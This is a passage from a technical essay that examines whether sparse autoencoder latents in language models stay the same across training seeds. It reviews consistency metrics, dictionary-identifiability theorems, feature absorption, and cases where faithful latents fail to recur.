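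Song and colleagues also tested whether latents with similar directions get similar explanations. GPT-4.1 wrote an explanation for each latent from the ten texts that activated it most strongly, then rated the similarity of each matched pair's explanations from 1 to 10. The average rating rose from 1.7 for pairs with the lowest cosines to 8.3 for those with the highest. In one pair from the top group, both latents respond to the word "births" in Wikipedia category tags, and their explanations were rated 10. In a pair from the bottom group, one latent responds to LaTeX symbols and the other to the start of code blocks in Go and Rust.

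The trend is clear, but the test is coarse. The top group covers every cosine from 0.58 to 1 and holds 83% of all pairs, but only 20 of those pairs went into its average, so the result can't show whether a pair at 0.65 shares a meaning as reliably as a pair at 0.95. One exception to the trend is a pair of latents with a cosine below 0.58. Both got explanations about the colour yellow and a rating of 9, although they would not count as a match at the usual threshold of 0.7. The preprint took the trend as a sign of "genuine stability in the learned semantic representations". The ACL version calls it a partial proxy for whether the latents are useful in later work.

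Paulo and Belrose found the opposite ranking on GPT-2, where ReLU and Gated SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more latents across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. The two set-ups differ in many ways, however. Paulo and Belrose report the fraction of latents shared, while Song and colleagues report PW-MCC. Song and colleagues also let each variant use its own best sparsity, and they trained on a sixteenth of the 8 billion tokens that Paulo and Belrose used for their main SAEs. Many latents in Song and colleagues' Standard SAEs were dead, which lowers the average. *Beyond SAEs* also suggests that neither design is always ahead, although it uses synthetic data and scores each SAE against the true dictionary. ReLU and TopK both scored 0.98 with about 3,000 true features, but with about 6,000, ReLU scored 0.97 and TopK 0.81. In Song and colleagues' much smaller synthetic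 test, TopK won by 0.97 to 0.63. TopK's lead on Pythia may therefore also depend on the set-up.

### From a prerequisite to routine reporting

In the preprint, Song and colleagues call consistency a "prerequisite for the scientific validity and practical utility" of SAE features. Taken literally, that means rejecting claims about features that lack it. In the ACL version, they ask only that consistency be reported as a standard measure beside reconstruction and sparsity, mainly by researchers who develop SAE designs, run benchmarks or train SAEs for others to use. They accept that a one-off applied project's budget may be better spent on longer training or a wider search over settings, as long as the researchers state the missing score as a limitation. They also say that consistency does not replace faithfulness, because a highly consistent dictionary can still yield plausible explanations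 that are wrong about the model.

The older demand partly remains in the ACL version. Its conclusion still describes high consistency as an "achievable and necessary standard", and an appendix still says that researchers must define and verify "sufficiently good" stability for claims about causality, safety verification or canonical understanding. This is hard to reconcile with the exemption for one-off work. A safety audit of a single model is a clear case of one-off applied work, so the exemption lets the auditor skip the score while the appendix requires it. Perhaps the exemption is only about how to spend money, and an auditor who skips the score should claim less, but the paper does not say so.

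Reporting is the easiest of the three demands to justify. Each SAE in these experiments took less than two days to train on a single GPU, and the largest matching took a few hours. A second run is a small requirement for a dictionary that many other people will build on, though it doubles the training compute for someone who needs only one SAE. The alternative that Song and colleagues allow may help in any case, because Paulo and Belrose found that longer training raises the overlap between seeds.

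The revised paper's first reason for reporting consistency is that it helps researchers compare designs, and Chanin's results support this. He trained four closely related versions of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each and ranked the versions for each seed. He then measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average agreement was 0.47 for the overall score on sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a labelled concept, and 0.07 when the test used only the best five latents. A researcher who had trained each version once could easily have picked a different winner with another seed. Strictly, this is an argument for running benchmarks on several seeds, and PW-MCC does not replace those benchmarks. But once the extra SAEs exist, computing PW-MCC as well takes little extra work.

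Consistency may also be worth optimising. In a TopK SAE, a larger k always improves reconstruction, so reconstruction alone can't show where to stop. Song and colleagues expect PW-MCC to fall when k is too small or too large, and they suggest using it to help choose k. They warn, however, that high consistency with poor reconstruction may mean that the SAE reliably learns an incomplete set of features. This is a realistic worry because most of the variants on Pythia were most consistent at the sparsest setting tried, and a search guided by PW-MCC alone would not detect the problem. They also warn that consistency scores may favour frequent patterns. Latents for minority groups, low-resource languages or unusual behaviours may recur less often, and researchers who select for consistency could overlook them.

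Rejecting claims would require a consistency threshold, and Song and colleagues don't offer one. A threshold for whole dictionaries would also misjudge many individual latents, so a claim about a single latent needs evidence about that latent. In the TopK experiment on Pythia, 345 matched pairs had a cosine below 0.2, which is close to what random directions would give. A claim about any of those latents would pass because the dictionary as a whole scores 0.82. A claim about a latent that recurs in every run of the Standard SAE would fail because that dictionary scores only 0.47.

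### Four objections

Song and colleagues answer four objections, in the main text of the preprint and in an appendix of the ACL version. They attribute to Paulo and Belrose the objection that consistency is fundamentally unachievable and that latents are merely a pragmatic decomposition. They reply that TopK SAEs reach a consistency of about 0.80 and that a pragmatic decomposition is more useful if its parts are stable. The attribution overstates what Paulo and Belrose wrote. Paulo and Belrose called the decomposition pragmatic, and their preprint says that SAEs "seem to diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale", but they also reported that some designs and longer training give more overlap between runs.

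This is a good answer to anyone who thinks high consistency is impossible, at least for SAEs of the sizes they tested. It is weaker evidence about larger ones. TopK's score fell only from 0.82 to 0.79 between the Pythia SAEs and the Gemma SAEs, which are four times as wide, and that is mildly encouraging. But Paulo and Belrose found their 30% overlap in SAEs with twice as many latents as the Gemma ones, on a model with 8 billion parameters. The reply also doesn't address part of the objection. Song and colleagues cite earlier findings that several incompatible explanations can fit the same model behaviour. If every run arrives at the same explanation, that shows the training procedure favours it, but the other explanations might fit just as well.

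Another objection is that a strict standard could stifle exploratory research, and that interpretability can be good enough without perfect consistency. Song and colleagues concede that exploring the latents of a single run has value, and they ask for verified stability only where a claim aims at scientific robustness. They include causal claims in this category, which seems too broad. The natural way to test whether a direction causes a certain output is to intervene on it in the model, and if the result is clear, finding a matching latent in another dictionary adds little. Their other example, canonical understanding, fits better, because a claim to have found the model's own set of features is undermined when the next run finds a different set.

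Some researchers care more about higher-level concepts and circuits than about individual latents, and see stable latents as a distraction. Song and colleagues reply that a circuit is suspect if the latents used to describe it change between runs. This is right for circuits whose nodes are individual latents, but not necessarily for higher-level descriptions, because two different sets of latents could lead to the same broad account of a model. Barez and colleagues note that often fewer than half of the features stay the same across seeds, but that broader semantic clusters may be more consistent. Song and colleagues list looser kinds of equivalence, such as agreement between whole subspaces, as future work. Neither side can claim much about higher-level accounts until someone has tested whether they stay the same across seeds.

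The remaining objection is that the field will move towards more consistent SAEs without anyone demanding it. Song and colleagues answer that instability is still under-reported and that shared measures and benchmarks would speed up progress. They have a point about reporting. Barez and colleagues warn that two SAE designs may differ less from each other than seeds of the same design do, and find that few published comparisons have rigorously accounted for this. It is impossible to tell whether the designs would have become more consistent without pressure, because the call for consistency has already been made.

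### Who reports consistency now

Barez and colleagues recommend in their survey that researchers report stability across seeds, the share of dead latents and the rate of near-duplicates alongside reconstruction loss. This is close to what Song and colleagues ask for in the ACL version. On interpretation, the survey leans towards Paulo and Belrose, advising researchers to present SAE features as "one valid approximate decomposition rather than the true features". The two recommendations are reasonably compatible, because a reader can want to know how much a decomposition varies without believing that there is a single correct one.

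Several recent papers already report agreement across seeds, but in different ways. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* follows Paulo and Belrose and gives three measures. *Beyond SAEs* gives one score for decoder directions and another for activations. *PhysSAE* trains three SAEs for each of its physics networks and interprets a low mean cosine, about 0.35, as a sign that the runs found different but equally valid decompositions. It adds that its measure of where causal effects are located is stable when the network itself is retrained, even though the latents differ between SAE seeds. Readers could still draw different conclusions from a reported score, since another author might have taken the same 0.35 as a reason to distrust the latents.

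In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used the consistency check to support a claim about which kinds of step reasoning models take. They averaged a model's activations over each sentence of its reasoning and trained very small TopK SAEs on the averages, so that each latent would stand for one kind of step. Because the resulting list of steps was meant to describe the model, they had to show that it didn't depend on the choice of seed.

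Venhoff and colleagues retrained a 15-latent SAE for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model five times with different seeds and matched the latents in all ten pairs of runs. On average, 93.3% of latents, or 14 out of 15, had a match with a cosine above 0.7, and the mean cosine was 0.886. They conclude that the latents come mainly from the structure of the activations and only a little from the seed. They caution that their SAEs are far smaller than the dictionaries in which Paulo and Belrose found instability, so the result is not evidence that those dictionaries are more stable than they seemed.

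The check also varies only the seed, which is one of several choices behind the list. Venhoff and colleagues tried dictionaries with 5 to 50 latents, used a language model to score how complete, consistent and distinct each one's categories were, and settled on sizes between 5 and 15 depending on the reasoning model. A dictionary with 10 or 20 latents might have divided the same reasoning differently, and just as reliably across seeds.

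## Whether a consistent latent must be a faithful one

When independent training runs keep producing the same latents, a natural explanation is that the latents belong to the model and every run has found them. If that were the only possible explanation, consistency would establish faithfulness. Song and colleagues say that consistency is no substitute for faithfulness, but they come close to treating it as one when they call PW-MCC a "justifiable proxy" for agreement with the true features when those features are unknown.

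### When sparse data have only one dictionary

The best support for the idea is mathematical. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, consider inputs that are exact sums of at most k directions from a fixed list, and ask when the inputs alone reveal the list. Their main assumption is the spark condition. If A is the dictionary, and f and f′ are codes with at most k non-zero entries, then

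Af = Af′ implies f = f′

In other words, two different sparse codes never produce the same input. This is the same as requiring every set of 2k directions to be linearly independent, because the difference between two such codes has at most 2k non-zero entries. A dictionary that contains the same direction twice fails this requirement, since either copy can replace the other.

Hillar and Sommer prove that, given enough varied inputs, any other dictionary of the same size that reproduces them all exactly with at most k directions each must contain the same directions, up to order and scale. The proof is easiest to follow with 16 features, three of them active in each input:

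1. Inputs that mix the same three features lie in one three-dimensional subspace. There are 560 ways to choose three features from 16, so there are 560 subspaces.
2. A rival dictionary with 16 directions also has only 560 combinations of three. If each true combination supplies 1,680 inputs, at least three of those inputs must use the same combination in the rival dictionary, because 1,680 is 3 × 560. Three varied inputs fix a three-dimensional subspace, so the two combinations span the same one.
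3. The subspaces that contain a given feature have only that feature's line in common. Once the subspaces match, the lines must match too, and so the rival dictionary contains the same 16 directions.

The proof uses 940,800 inputs (560 × 1,680). The general formula is k·C(d,k)², where d is the number of features and C(d,k) is the number of ways to choose k of them.

Song and colleagues apply this to TopK SAEs, which have at most k active latents by design. If a TopK SAE also reconstructs a varied enough data set with almost no error and satisfies the spark condition, then any other TopK SAE that does the same must learn the same dictionary. They suggest testing the spark condition by decoding a sparse code, encoding the result, and checking whether the original code comes back. If it always does, the condition holds, because the encoder returns only one code per input and could not recover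 two sparse codes that decode to the same input. But a researcher can only test a sample of codes.

In this argument, near-perfect sparse reconstruction forces each run to find the true dictionary, and the runs agree as a result. To infer from their agreement that they have found the true dictionary, one must also rule out other reasons for them to agree.

### The synthetic test

Song and colleagues tested the idea on data with known features. They drew 16 random directions in 8 dimensions and made 50,000 inputs, each a sum of three of the directions with random Gaussian coefficients. They trained TopK and Standard SAEs with 16 latents and five seeds each. The GT-MCC scores given earlier, 0.97 for TopK and 0.63 (about chance level) for Standard, come from these runs. For both designs, PW-MCC followed GT-MCC during training and ended near the same value. The Standard SAE's score peaked at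 0.72 and then fell.

If two runs each have a latent within 14 degrees of a true direction (a cosine of 0.97), the two latents can be at most 28 degrees apart, so their cosine is at least 0.88. Latents close to the same true direction must therefore be close to each other. The reverse doesn't follow, since two latents can point in exactly the same direction and both be far from any true feature.

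The test also gave the runs little to agree on besides the true directions. Each data point was a sum of three directions from a list of 16, which fits the SAE's assumptions. The SAEs also had the right number of latents and, for TopK, the right k. Under those conditions, PW-MCC is a good guide to recovery. Testing whether it can mislead would require a setting in which the SAE's assumptions are wrong in the same way for every run.

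The data may also explain part of the gap between the two designs. Gaussian coefficients are negative half of the time, but a ReLU latent cannot subtract its direction. A Standard SAE would therefore need two latents for each feature, 32 in all, and it had 16. The TopK encoder in Song and colleagues' proof keeps negative values. If the TopK encoder in the test did too, it had an advantage unrelated to how the two designs enforce sparsity.

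### How far the conditions hold in a language model

In *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) improve on the original theorem in several ways, including by reducing the data it needs. They show that the inputs don't have to cover every combination of features. For 16 features, 16 well-chosen combinations with 1,121 inputs each are enough. Hillar and Sommer also give a version for randomly drawn coefficients that needs only k + 1 inputs per combination. The table compares these requirements for the synthetic test and for an SAE like Song and colleagues' best one on Pythia 160M, which had 16,384 latents with 20 active.

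| | 16 features, 3 active | 16,384 latents, 20 active |
|---|---|---|
| original theorem | 940,800 inputs | about 10¹³³ |
| selected combinations only | 17,936 | about 10⁷¹ |
| random coefficients, every combination covered | 2,240 | about 10⁶⁷ |
| data used in training | 50,000 | 500 million |

The synthetic test does not meet the requirements of the original theorem, but it does meet those of the version for random coefficients. It has 50,000 inputs, or about 89 per combination, and that version requires only four per combination. Hillar and Sommer state that version for coefficients drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, but the proof works for any continuous distribution, including a Gaussian. The language model SAE is nowhere near meeting any of the requirements, and no training set could bring it close.

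This removes the guarantee, but it doesn't show that the dictionary is wrong. Garfinkle and Hillar stress that all of their conditions are sufficient but that nobody has shown them to be necessary. In their simulations with small dictionaries, recovery became almost certain with a small fraction of the inputs required by the proof. Hillar and Sommer also report experiments that needed less data than their theorems require. So 500 million tokens might be enough to determine a dictionary of 16,384 latents, but the theorem gives no reason to think so.

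The spark condition is easy to check in the synthetic case, where there are 8,008 sets of six directions to test for independence. With 16,384 latents and 20 active, there are more than 10¹²⁰ sets of 40 to test. The problem is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. A randomly drawn dictionary will almost certainly pass, but a trained one may contain near-duplicate directions, which bring it close to failing. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found latents with nearly identical decoder directions, especially among those that contribute most to the total activation.

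Real SAEs also leave some reconstruction error. Garfinkle and Hillar prove that if every reconstruction is off by at most ε, and ε is below a certain limit, then each recovered direction is off by at most a constant times ε. The constant and the limit depend on the dictionary and the data, and computing them is impractical in general, so it is unclear whether a typical SAE's error is small enough.

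The number of latents is another difficulty, because nobody knows how many features a language model has. Garfinkle and Hillar allow for a dictionary that is too large, but their guarantee weakens quickly as the dictionary grows. In the 16-feature example with the selected combinations, a dictionary of 18 directions must contain at least 12 of the true ones. With 24 directions, the theorem no longer guarantees that it contains any.

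The most important assumption is that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. This is a hypothesis about language models, and the evidence supports it in many cases but not all. A model might represent some things along curves, or with a direction that changes with context. The number of active features could also vary widely from token to token, while a TopK SAE always uses k. Training an SAE on such a model would still produce a dictionary, and different seeds might well produce similar ones, but there would be no true list of directions for them to match.

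### Ways for every run to be wrong

Some procedures produce consistent results by construction. Two runs with the same seed and the same data produce the same SAE. If a researcher drew the decoder directions at random once, froze them, and trained only the encoder, every run would have a PW-MCC of 1 with every other, even though the directions were fixed before training began. Principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, are a less artificial example. Computing them from the same activations always gives the same directions, up to sign. But they are at right angles to one another, so Pythia 160M's 768 dimensions allow at most 768 of them, and they can't separate features that outnumber the dimensions.

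The runs in these cases could not have produced different results, so no experiment is needed and nobody would mistake the results for discoveries. The results of ordinary SAE runs can vary more, but the runs share data, a loss function and settings, any of which can cause the same error in every run.

Suppose an SAE has one latent for "animal" and another for "mammal", with perpendicular directions of length 1, and both fire with strength 1 on the word "dog". The L1 penalty applies to their total activation, which is 2. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions gives the same reconstruction with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The SAE can therefore lower its loss by giving mammals a latent that includes the animal direction and keeping the "animal" latent for other animals. Researchers call this feature absorption. Someone who used the "animal" latent to find animals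 would miss every dog. The Arabic-script latent that Bricken and colleagues studied, which skips some instances of the prefix "al-" that another latent fires on, may be an example of absorption.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, shows that this follows from the loss function. The paper derives conditions that every local optimum must satisfy, one of which is that no latent fires only when another latent is also firing. A "mammal" latent on top of an "animal" latent breaks this rule, even if the model represents the two concepts that way. Because the rule holds at every local optimum, changing the seed cannot avoid it. Runs may still divide the animals differently, since there may be many local optima. The claim that absorbed latents recur across seeds is therefore an inference from the theory, not a measurement.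 Dorrell studies the L1 loss with an ideal encoder, while most SAEs in the consistency debate use TopK. The same pressure probably exists with TopK, because a merged latent takes up one of the k places instead of two.

Dorrell also shows that the problem can be rewritten as a convex one if the number of latents is at least N(N+1)/2, where N is the number of activations in the training data. For 1,000 activations, that means 500,500 latents. In such a wide dictionary, each ray of data (activations that point the same way and differ only in length) gets its own latent. Different runs would agree because the training data determine the solution, but the dictionary would be little more than a list of the training data. Real SAEs are far narrower, but the example shows that removing the bad local minima that make seeds disagree would not necessarily bring the dictionary closer to the model's features.

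An SAE limited to too few active latents per input can reduce its error by merging features that often occur together. Suppose two orthogonal features each have strength 1 when present. Both are present in 80% of inputs, and each appears alone in 10%. The SAE has two latents but can use only one per input. If each latent represents one feature, the SAE misses one of the features whenever both are present, and its average squared error is 0.8. If one latent instead points halfway between the features and the other represents one of them, the error drops to 0.05. Any well-trained run should therefore learn the merged latent, which would match almost exactly across runs. Yet its cosine with either true feature is only about 0.7.

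Song and colleagues varied k from 2 to 16, with five runs per value, on synthetic data with 40 features, 8 of them active per input. GT-MCC peaked at k = 8. It fell steeply for smaller values and more gradually for larger ones, so they recommend choosing a k somewhat above one's best guess. They write that PW-MCC also falls at both extremes, but they report only GT-MCC results for this sweep. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether runs with too small a k agree with each other, which is the question that matters here.

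Another weakness of the set-up is that the inputs had only 8 dimensions, and almost any 8 directions can reproduce any such input exactly. The spark condition fails, so even perfect reconstruction at the correct k would not identify the true dictionary. For Pythia 160M, nobody knows the correct k. PW-MCC was highest at the smallest k tested, 20, which might mean that 20 is close to correct, or that such a small k makes every run merge the same features.

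Heap and colleagues got plausible explanations from SAEs on random-weight transformers, but that result doesn't show whether such SAEs also agree across seeds. There is reason to expect some agreement, because even a random transformer gives different tokens different activations, and every run could learn latents for the common tokens. Such latents would be faithful in a limited sense, since the activations carry information about the tokens, but they would not show what a model learns in training.

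To settle this, a researcher could train several SAEs on a language model and several more on a copy with random weights, then compare the two PW-MCC scores. The experiment would take fairly little compute. If the score were 0.8 for the trained model and 0.2 for the random copy, most of the agreement would depend on what the model had learned. If the random copy's score were 0.7, most of the agreement might come from the text and the SAE.

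### How much agreement counts as evidence

In all of these cases, agreement between runs is still evidence of faithfulness, though not proof. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the runs were to agree even if the latent were unfaithful. Retraining with a new seed is a good test for accidents of initialisation, which rarely recur by chance in a space of 768 dimensions, but not for absorption, merging or structure in the text, because those causes are present in every run.

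In an invented example, a researcher thinks a latent has a 50% chance of being faithful, a 30% chance of being a distortion that the method tends to produce in every run, and a 20% chance of being an accident of the seed. Faithful latents and shared distortions both reappear in a second run 90% of the time, and accidents 5% of the time. If the latent reappears, the probability that it is faithful rises from 50% to 62%, and the probability that it is an accident falls to about 1%. Even if the latent reappears in a hundred more runs, the probability that it is faithful can't rise above 62.5%, because faithful latents and shared distortions reappear equally often.

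Getting past that limit requires changing something the runs have in common. Garfinkle and Hillar describe an example from the study of images. Algorithms that learn sparse dictionaries from small patches of natural images tend to find Gabor wavelets, which are short striped waves. Different algorithms find them in different image collections, and they resemble the filters that neuroscientists have estimated for cells in the visual cortex of mammals. The algorithms share a bias, since they all search for sparse or independent parts, but the brain measurements don't come from those algorithms. Such agreement is much stronger evidence than agreement between two seeds of one algorithm on one data set.

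For SAEs, the equivalent would be to look for the same latent after changing the training text, the sparsity setting or the SAE design. The choice of text seems to matter, since Dorrell found that real SAEs satisfy his optimality conditions on the data they were trained on and increasingly fail them as the data become less similar. An SAE is therefore fitted to its training text as well as to the model, and seeds that share the text share any distortions it causes. A latent that reappears after a change of text has passed a harder test than one that reappears after a change of seed. A latent that doesn't reappear in the new text is harder to interpret, because the feature may just be rare there.

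The most consistent latents may not be the easiest to understand. In Song and colleagues' SAEs, the most frequent latents were the most consistent. Zhang and Wang found that the latents with the largest share of the total activation were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. These two groups probably overlap, since the ten most frequent latents in Zhang and Wang's SAEs supply a median of 7.8% of the activation on an input, and over 30% in some SAEs. But Paulo and Belrose found that latents that recurred in more runs had better explanations on average. Both findings could be true if explanations improve with recurrence across most of the dictionary but get worse among the few latents with the largest share of the activation. Testing this would require measuring consistency and interpretability on the same latents.

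Zhang and Wang also question why stability is a requirement. They argue that researchers usually adopt such criteria without first saying what the latents are for. They start from the aim of giving explanations that people can understand, and derive five criteria: no redundancy, completeness, one concept per latent, no dead latents, and few active latents per input. These do not include agreement across seeds, though someone who started from reproducibility would probably add it.

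### Testing faithfulness directly

The possible errors differ, so finding them takes more than one test. Poor reconstruction is the easiest to detect. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal bound the original model's loss by the sum of three quantities: the loss of the model when it runs on the SAE's output, the average change in loss that the reconstruction causes, and a penalty for inputs that need latents outside a list collected beforehand. They obtained useful bounds for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. Later layers were much easier to certify than early ones in Llama, while the layer made little difference in GPT-2. An SAE with a frozen random decoder or far too small a k would probably do badly on this test. An SAE with absorption could pass easily, because absorption leaves the reconstruction intact.

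Finding absorption requires looking at the concept as well as the latent. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) uses two criteria from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben. A part of a model represents a concept if it is active when the concept appears in the input, and if manipulating it changes the role that the concept plays in the output. To apply the first criterion to an "animal" latent, a researcher would collect sentences about animals without using the latent and check how many of them make it fire. Explanations are usually written from the texts on which the latent fires most strongly, which leaves out the sentences about dogs on which it doesn't fire.

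A latent can also respond to more than its explanation covers, and random samples of text are poor at revealing this. Zhang and Wang imagine a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. It has only about a 10% chance of firing at all in a random sample of 1,000 tokens, so an explanation that mentions only Socrates would look fine. The test set therefore has to include enough cases where the latent fires, and they must be different from the ones used to write the explanation.

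Freiesleben's second criterion requires an intervention. In a well-known example, Anthropic researchers set a latent for transit infrastructure in Claude 3 Sonnet to five times its maximum activation. The model changed its answer from walking to walking across the bridge when asked for the best way to get to a nearby grocery store. Ronge and colleagues reproduced the basic effect in similar experiments with public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, but it depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the intervention and the context. They also had trouble telling latents with similar themes apart.

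Five times the maximum is also well outside the model's normal range. An experiment like this shows what a direction can do to the output, but not that the model uses it for that purpose on ordinary text. Removing the latent's contribution on ordinary text tests this more directly. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* found inert latents with excellent geometric matches, so a good match can't replace this test. Zhang and Wang make the same reservation about their own five criteria. Whether a latent has a causal role depends on how later layers use it in a given context, which can't be determined from the dictionary.

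A researcher can run all of these tests on a single dictionary, and a latent can pass them whether or not it appears in another run.

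## Whether a faithful latent must be consistent

A latent can do well on all of these tests and still have no counterpart in a run with another seed. Some researchers would discard such a latent because it looks like an artefact of the first run. In their preprint, Song and colleagues contrast features that recur across runs with the "ephemeral artifact" that a single run can produce. Gerasimov and colleagues, in a conference abstract, recommend stability across seeds as a "practical faithfulness filter", which makes sense only if most of the latents it removes are unfaithful.

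How strongly a missing match counts as evidence depends on how often faithful latents reappear. The invented latent from earlier had a 50% chance of being faithful, a 30% chance of being a shared distortion and a 20% chance of being an accident of the seed. With the same reappearance rates as before, a failure to reappear in the next run cuts the probability that the latent is faithful to 19%. If faithful latents reappeared only half of the time instead of 90%, the same failure would raise that probability slightly, from 50% to 53%, because it makes a shared distortion much less likely.

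Faithful latents could fail to recur for at least three reasons.

### More features than latents

A model may have more features than the SAE has latents. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common features and 500 latents. If each run recovers a random half of the features, every latent in every run is faithful, yet each has only a 50% chance of appearing in the next run.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that dictionaries leave out real information. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, they took latents from a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents and added them, one at a time, to an SAE with 768. If the reconstruction improved, the new latent had supplied information the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already represented the same information, which was now counted twice. Latents whose closest counterpart in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity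 below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction, and 657 of the 1,536 had no close counterpart.

One of these latents fires on the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller SAE have a cosine of about 0.3 with it. When it fires, the smaller SAE's error rises by 0.59, about twice as much as the larger SAE's. The latent has no match because the smaller dictionary has a gap, not because the latent is faulty. These SAEs differ in size as well as seed, but the same test would work on an unmatched latent from another seed.

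When an SAE has too few latents to cover every feature, rare features are the least likely to get one. Song and colleagues simulated 800 features in ten equal groups, with the most common group ten times as frequent as the rarest, and trained SAEs with 80 latents. The number of latents per group grew roughly as the group's frequency to the power of 1.34. By that formula, the most common group gets about 36 latents for its 80 features and the rarest gets fewer than two. In a larger simulation, with 400,000 features and 1,000 latents, rarer latents had worse matches in other runs. A rare feature can therefore be real and still get a latent in only a few runs. But an SAE with too few latents may also blend several features into one, so a rare latent that fails to recur is not necessarily faithful.

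### The wrong number of latents

Song and colleagues also ran two tests in which the number of latents did not match the number of features. In both, all features were equally common and eight were active in each input.

| Latents | True features | GT-MCC | PW-MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 80 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 80 | 800 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The top row looks like a counterexample to the necessity claim, because the SAEs recovered the true features almost perfectly and still differed from one another. Song and colleagues attribute this to "selection ambiguity". When an SAE has more latents than it needs, several can match the same true feature about equally well, so runs learn dictionaries that differ but are "individually valid".

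The scores don't quite establish that. GT-MCC covers only the 80 best-matching latents here, while PW-MCC covers all 160. If two latents each have a cosine of 0.95 with the same true direction and their errors are unrelated, their cosine with each other is about 0.90. If the 80 best latents agree across runs at that level, the remaining 80 pairs must average about 0.64 for PW-MCC to be 0.77. On this reading, the latents that recovered the features were consistent, and the inconsistency came from surplus latents that nobody had shown to be valid.

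The surplus latents might be extra copies of true features, as Song and colleagues suggest, or blends or noise. Comparing each one with its nearest true feature would show which. If they are copies, some of the disagreement between runs comes from the one-to-one matching. Suppose one run has three latents for a feature and another has one. PW-MCC finds a good match for only one of the three. Nearest-neighbour matching, which Gerasimov and colleagues use, would count all three as recurring.

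With 80 latents for 800 features, GT-MCC scores every latent. But it matches each latent against 800 features, while PW-MCC matches it against only 80 latents, and a larger pool makes a close match more likely by chance. That probably explains part of the gap between 0.75 and 0.60. Song and colleagues call PW-MCC a "practical lower bound" on GT-MCC in their simulations. Low agreement would then be compatible with fairly good recovery, although the frozen random decoder shows that the bound can't hold in general.

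### Concepts with more than one dimension

A concept may also take up a whole plane instead of a single direction. Suppose one run has latents along two perpendicular directions, e₁ and e₂, and another has latents along the same axes rotated by an angle θ:

f₁ = cos θ · e₁ + sin θ · e₂
f₂ = −sin θ · e₁ + cos θ · e₂

Either pair can describe any point in the plane, because

a·e₁ + b·e₂ = (a cos θ + b sin θ)·f₁ + (b cos θ − a sin θ)·f₂

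For example, if we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the point 1·e₁ + 3·e₂ can also be written as 2.83·f₁ + 1.41·f₂. Some points need negative coefficients, so an SAE whose activations can't be negative would need two latents per axis, one for each direction, but the two descriptions would still be equally accurate.

Sparsity can favor one pair of latents over the other. If most points lie along e₁ or e₂, the unrotated pair needs only one active latent for each of those points, while the rotated pair needs two, and the L1 penalty is 1 instead of 1.41. If the points are spread evenly around a circle, neither pair has an advantage. The ambiguity is therefore much greater when the model uses the plane as a whole than when the plane just contains two separate features.

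At 45 degrees, every cosine between the two pairs is 0.71 in size, which barely passes the usual threshold of 0.7. In three dimensions, all of the latents can fall below the threshold. Measured along the first run's axes, the second run's directions might be (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. These are perpendicular and span the same space, but no cosine between the two sets exceeds 0.67, so the shared fraction is zero even though both runs describe the concept perfectly.

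Language models seem to represent some concepts this way. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that in Llama 3.1 8B, the days of the week lie on a loop and colours lie on a curved surface with hue running around it. When they moved the activations gradually from the centre of one concept value towards another, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output changed smoothly. This suggests that the model uses these shapes.

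An SAE can represent such a shape with a few latents that together span it, or with many latents that each cover a small part, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. The SAEs they trained combined the two approaches, and needed far more latents to reconstruct a shape than the shape has dimensions. For calendar years, some latents responded to the final digit, so they fired every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

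Different runs could divide a shape in different places. If hue formed a perfect circle, one run might have six latents centred on red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta, and another might centre its six on the colours in between. Each latent would be 30 degrees from its nearest neighbours in the other run, a cosine of 0.87. Such pairs would easily count as matches, even though none of the first run's colour names would fit the second run's latents.

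Bhalla and colleagues suggest that equivalent bases and tilings can explain why SAEs disagree across seeds. This is plausible, but they have not tested it directly, because their experiments vary the SAE's design, width and sparsity but not its seed.

### Coarser and finer latents

Runs may also describe the same thing at different levels of detail. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one. Sparsity favours the nine combined latents, even though colour and shape are the simpler units.

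The same choice could make latents differ between seeds. Suppose an SAE has seven latents. It uses six for the individual colours and shapes, and the seventh for a combination. If all nine combinations are equally common, nothing favours one over another, so a latent for blue squares would appear in about one run in nine. It could still fire only on blue squares, and removing it could change what the model does with them. But if the model represents colour and shape separately, the latent is not one of the model's own units.

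To see whether real latents are combinations of this sort, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The second SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so they missed much of what distinguishes the latents.

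Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and that researchers should choose the size to suit the task. They varied size, not seed, so extending their results to seed variance is an inference. It seems reasonable because an SAE of fixed size still has to split its latents between new features and finer versions of old ones, and small differences early in training could change the split.

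### What unstable latents in GPT-2 do

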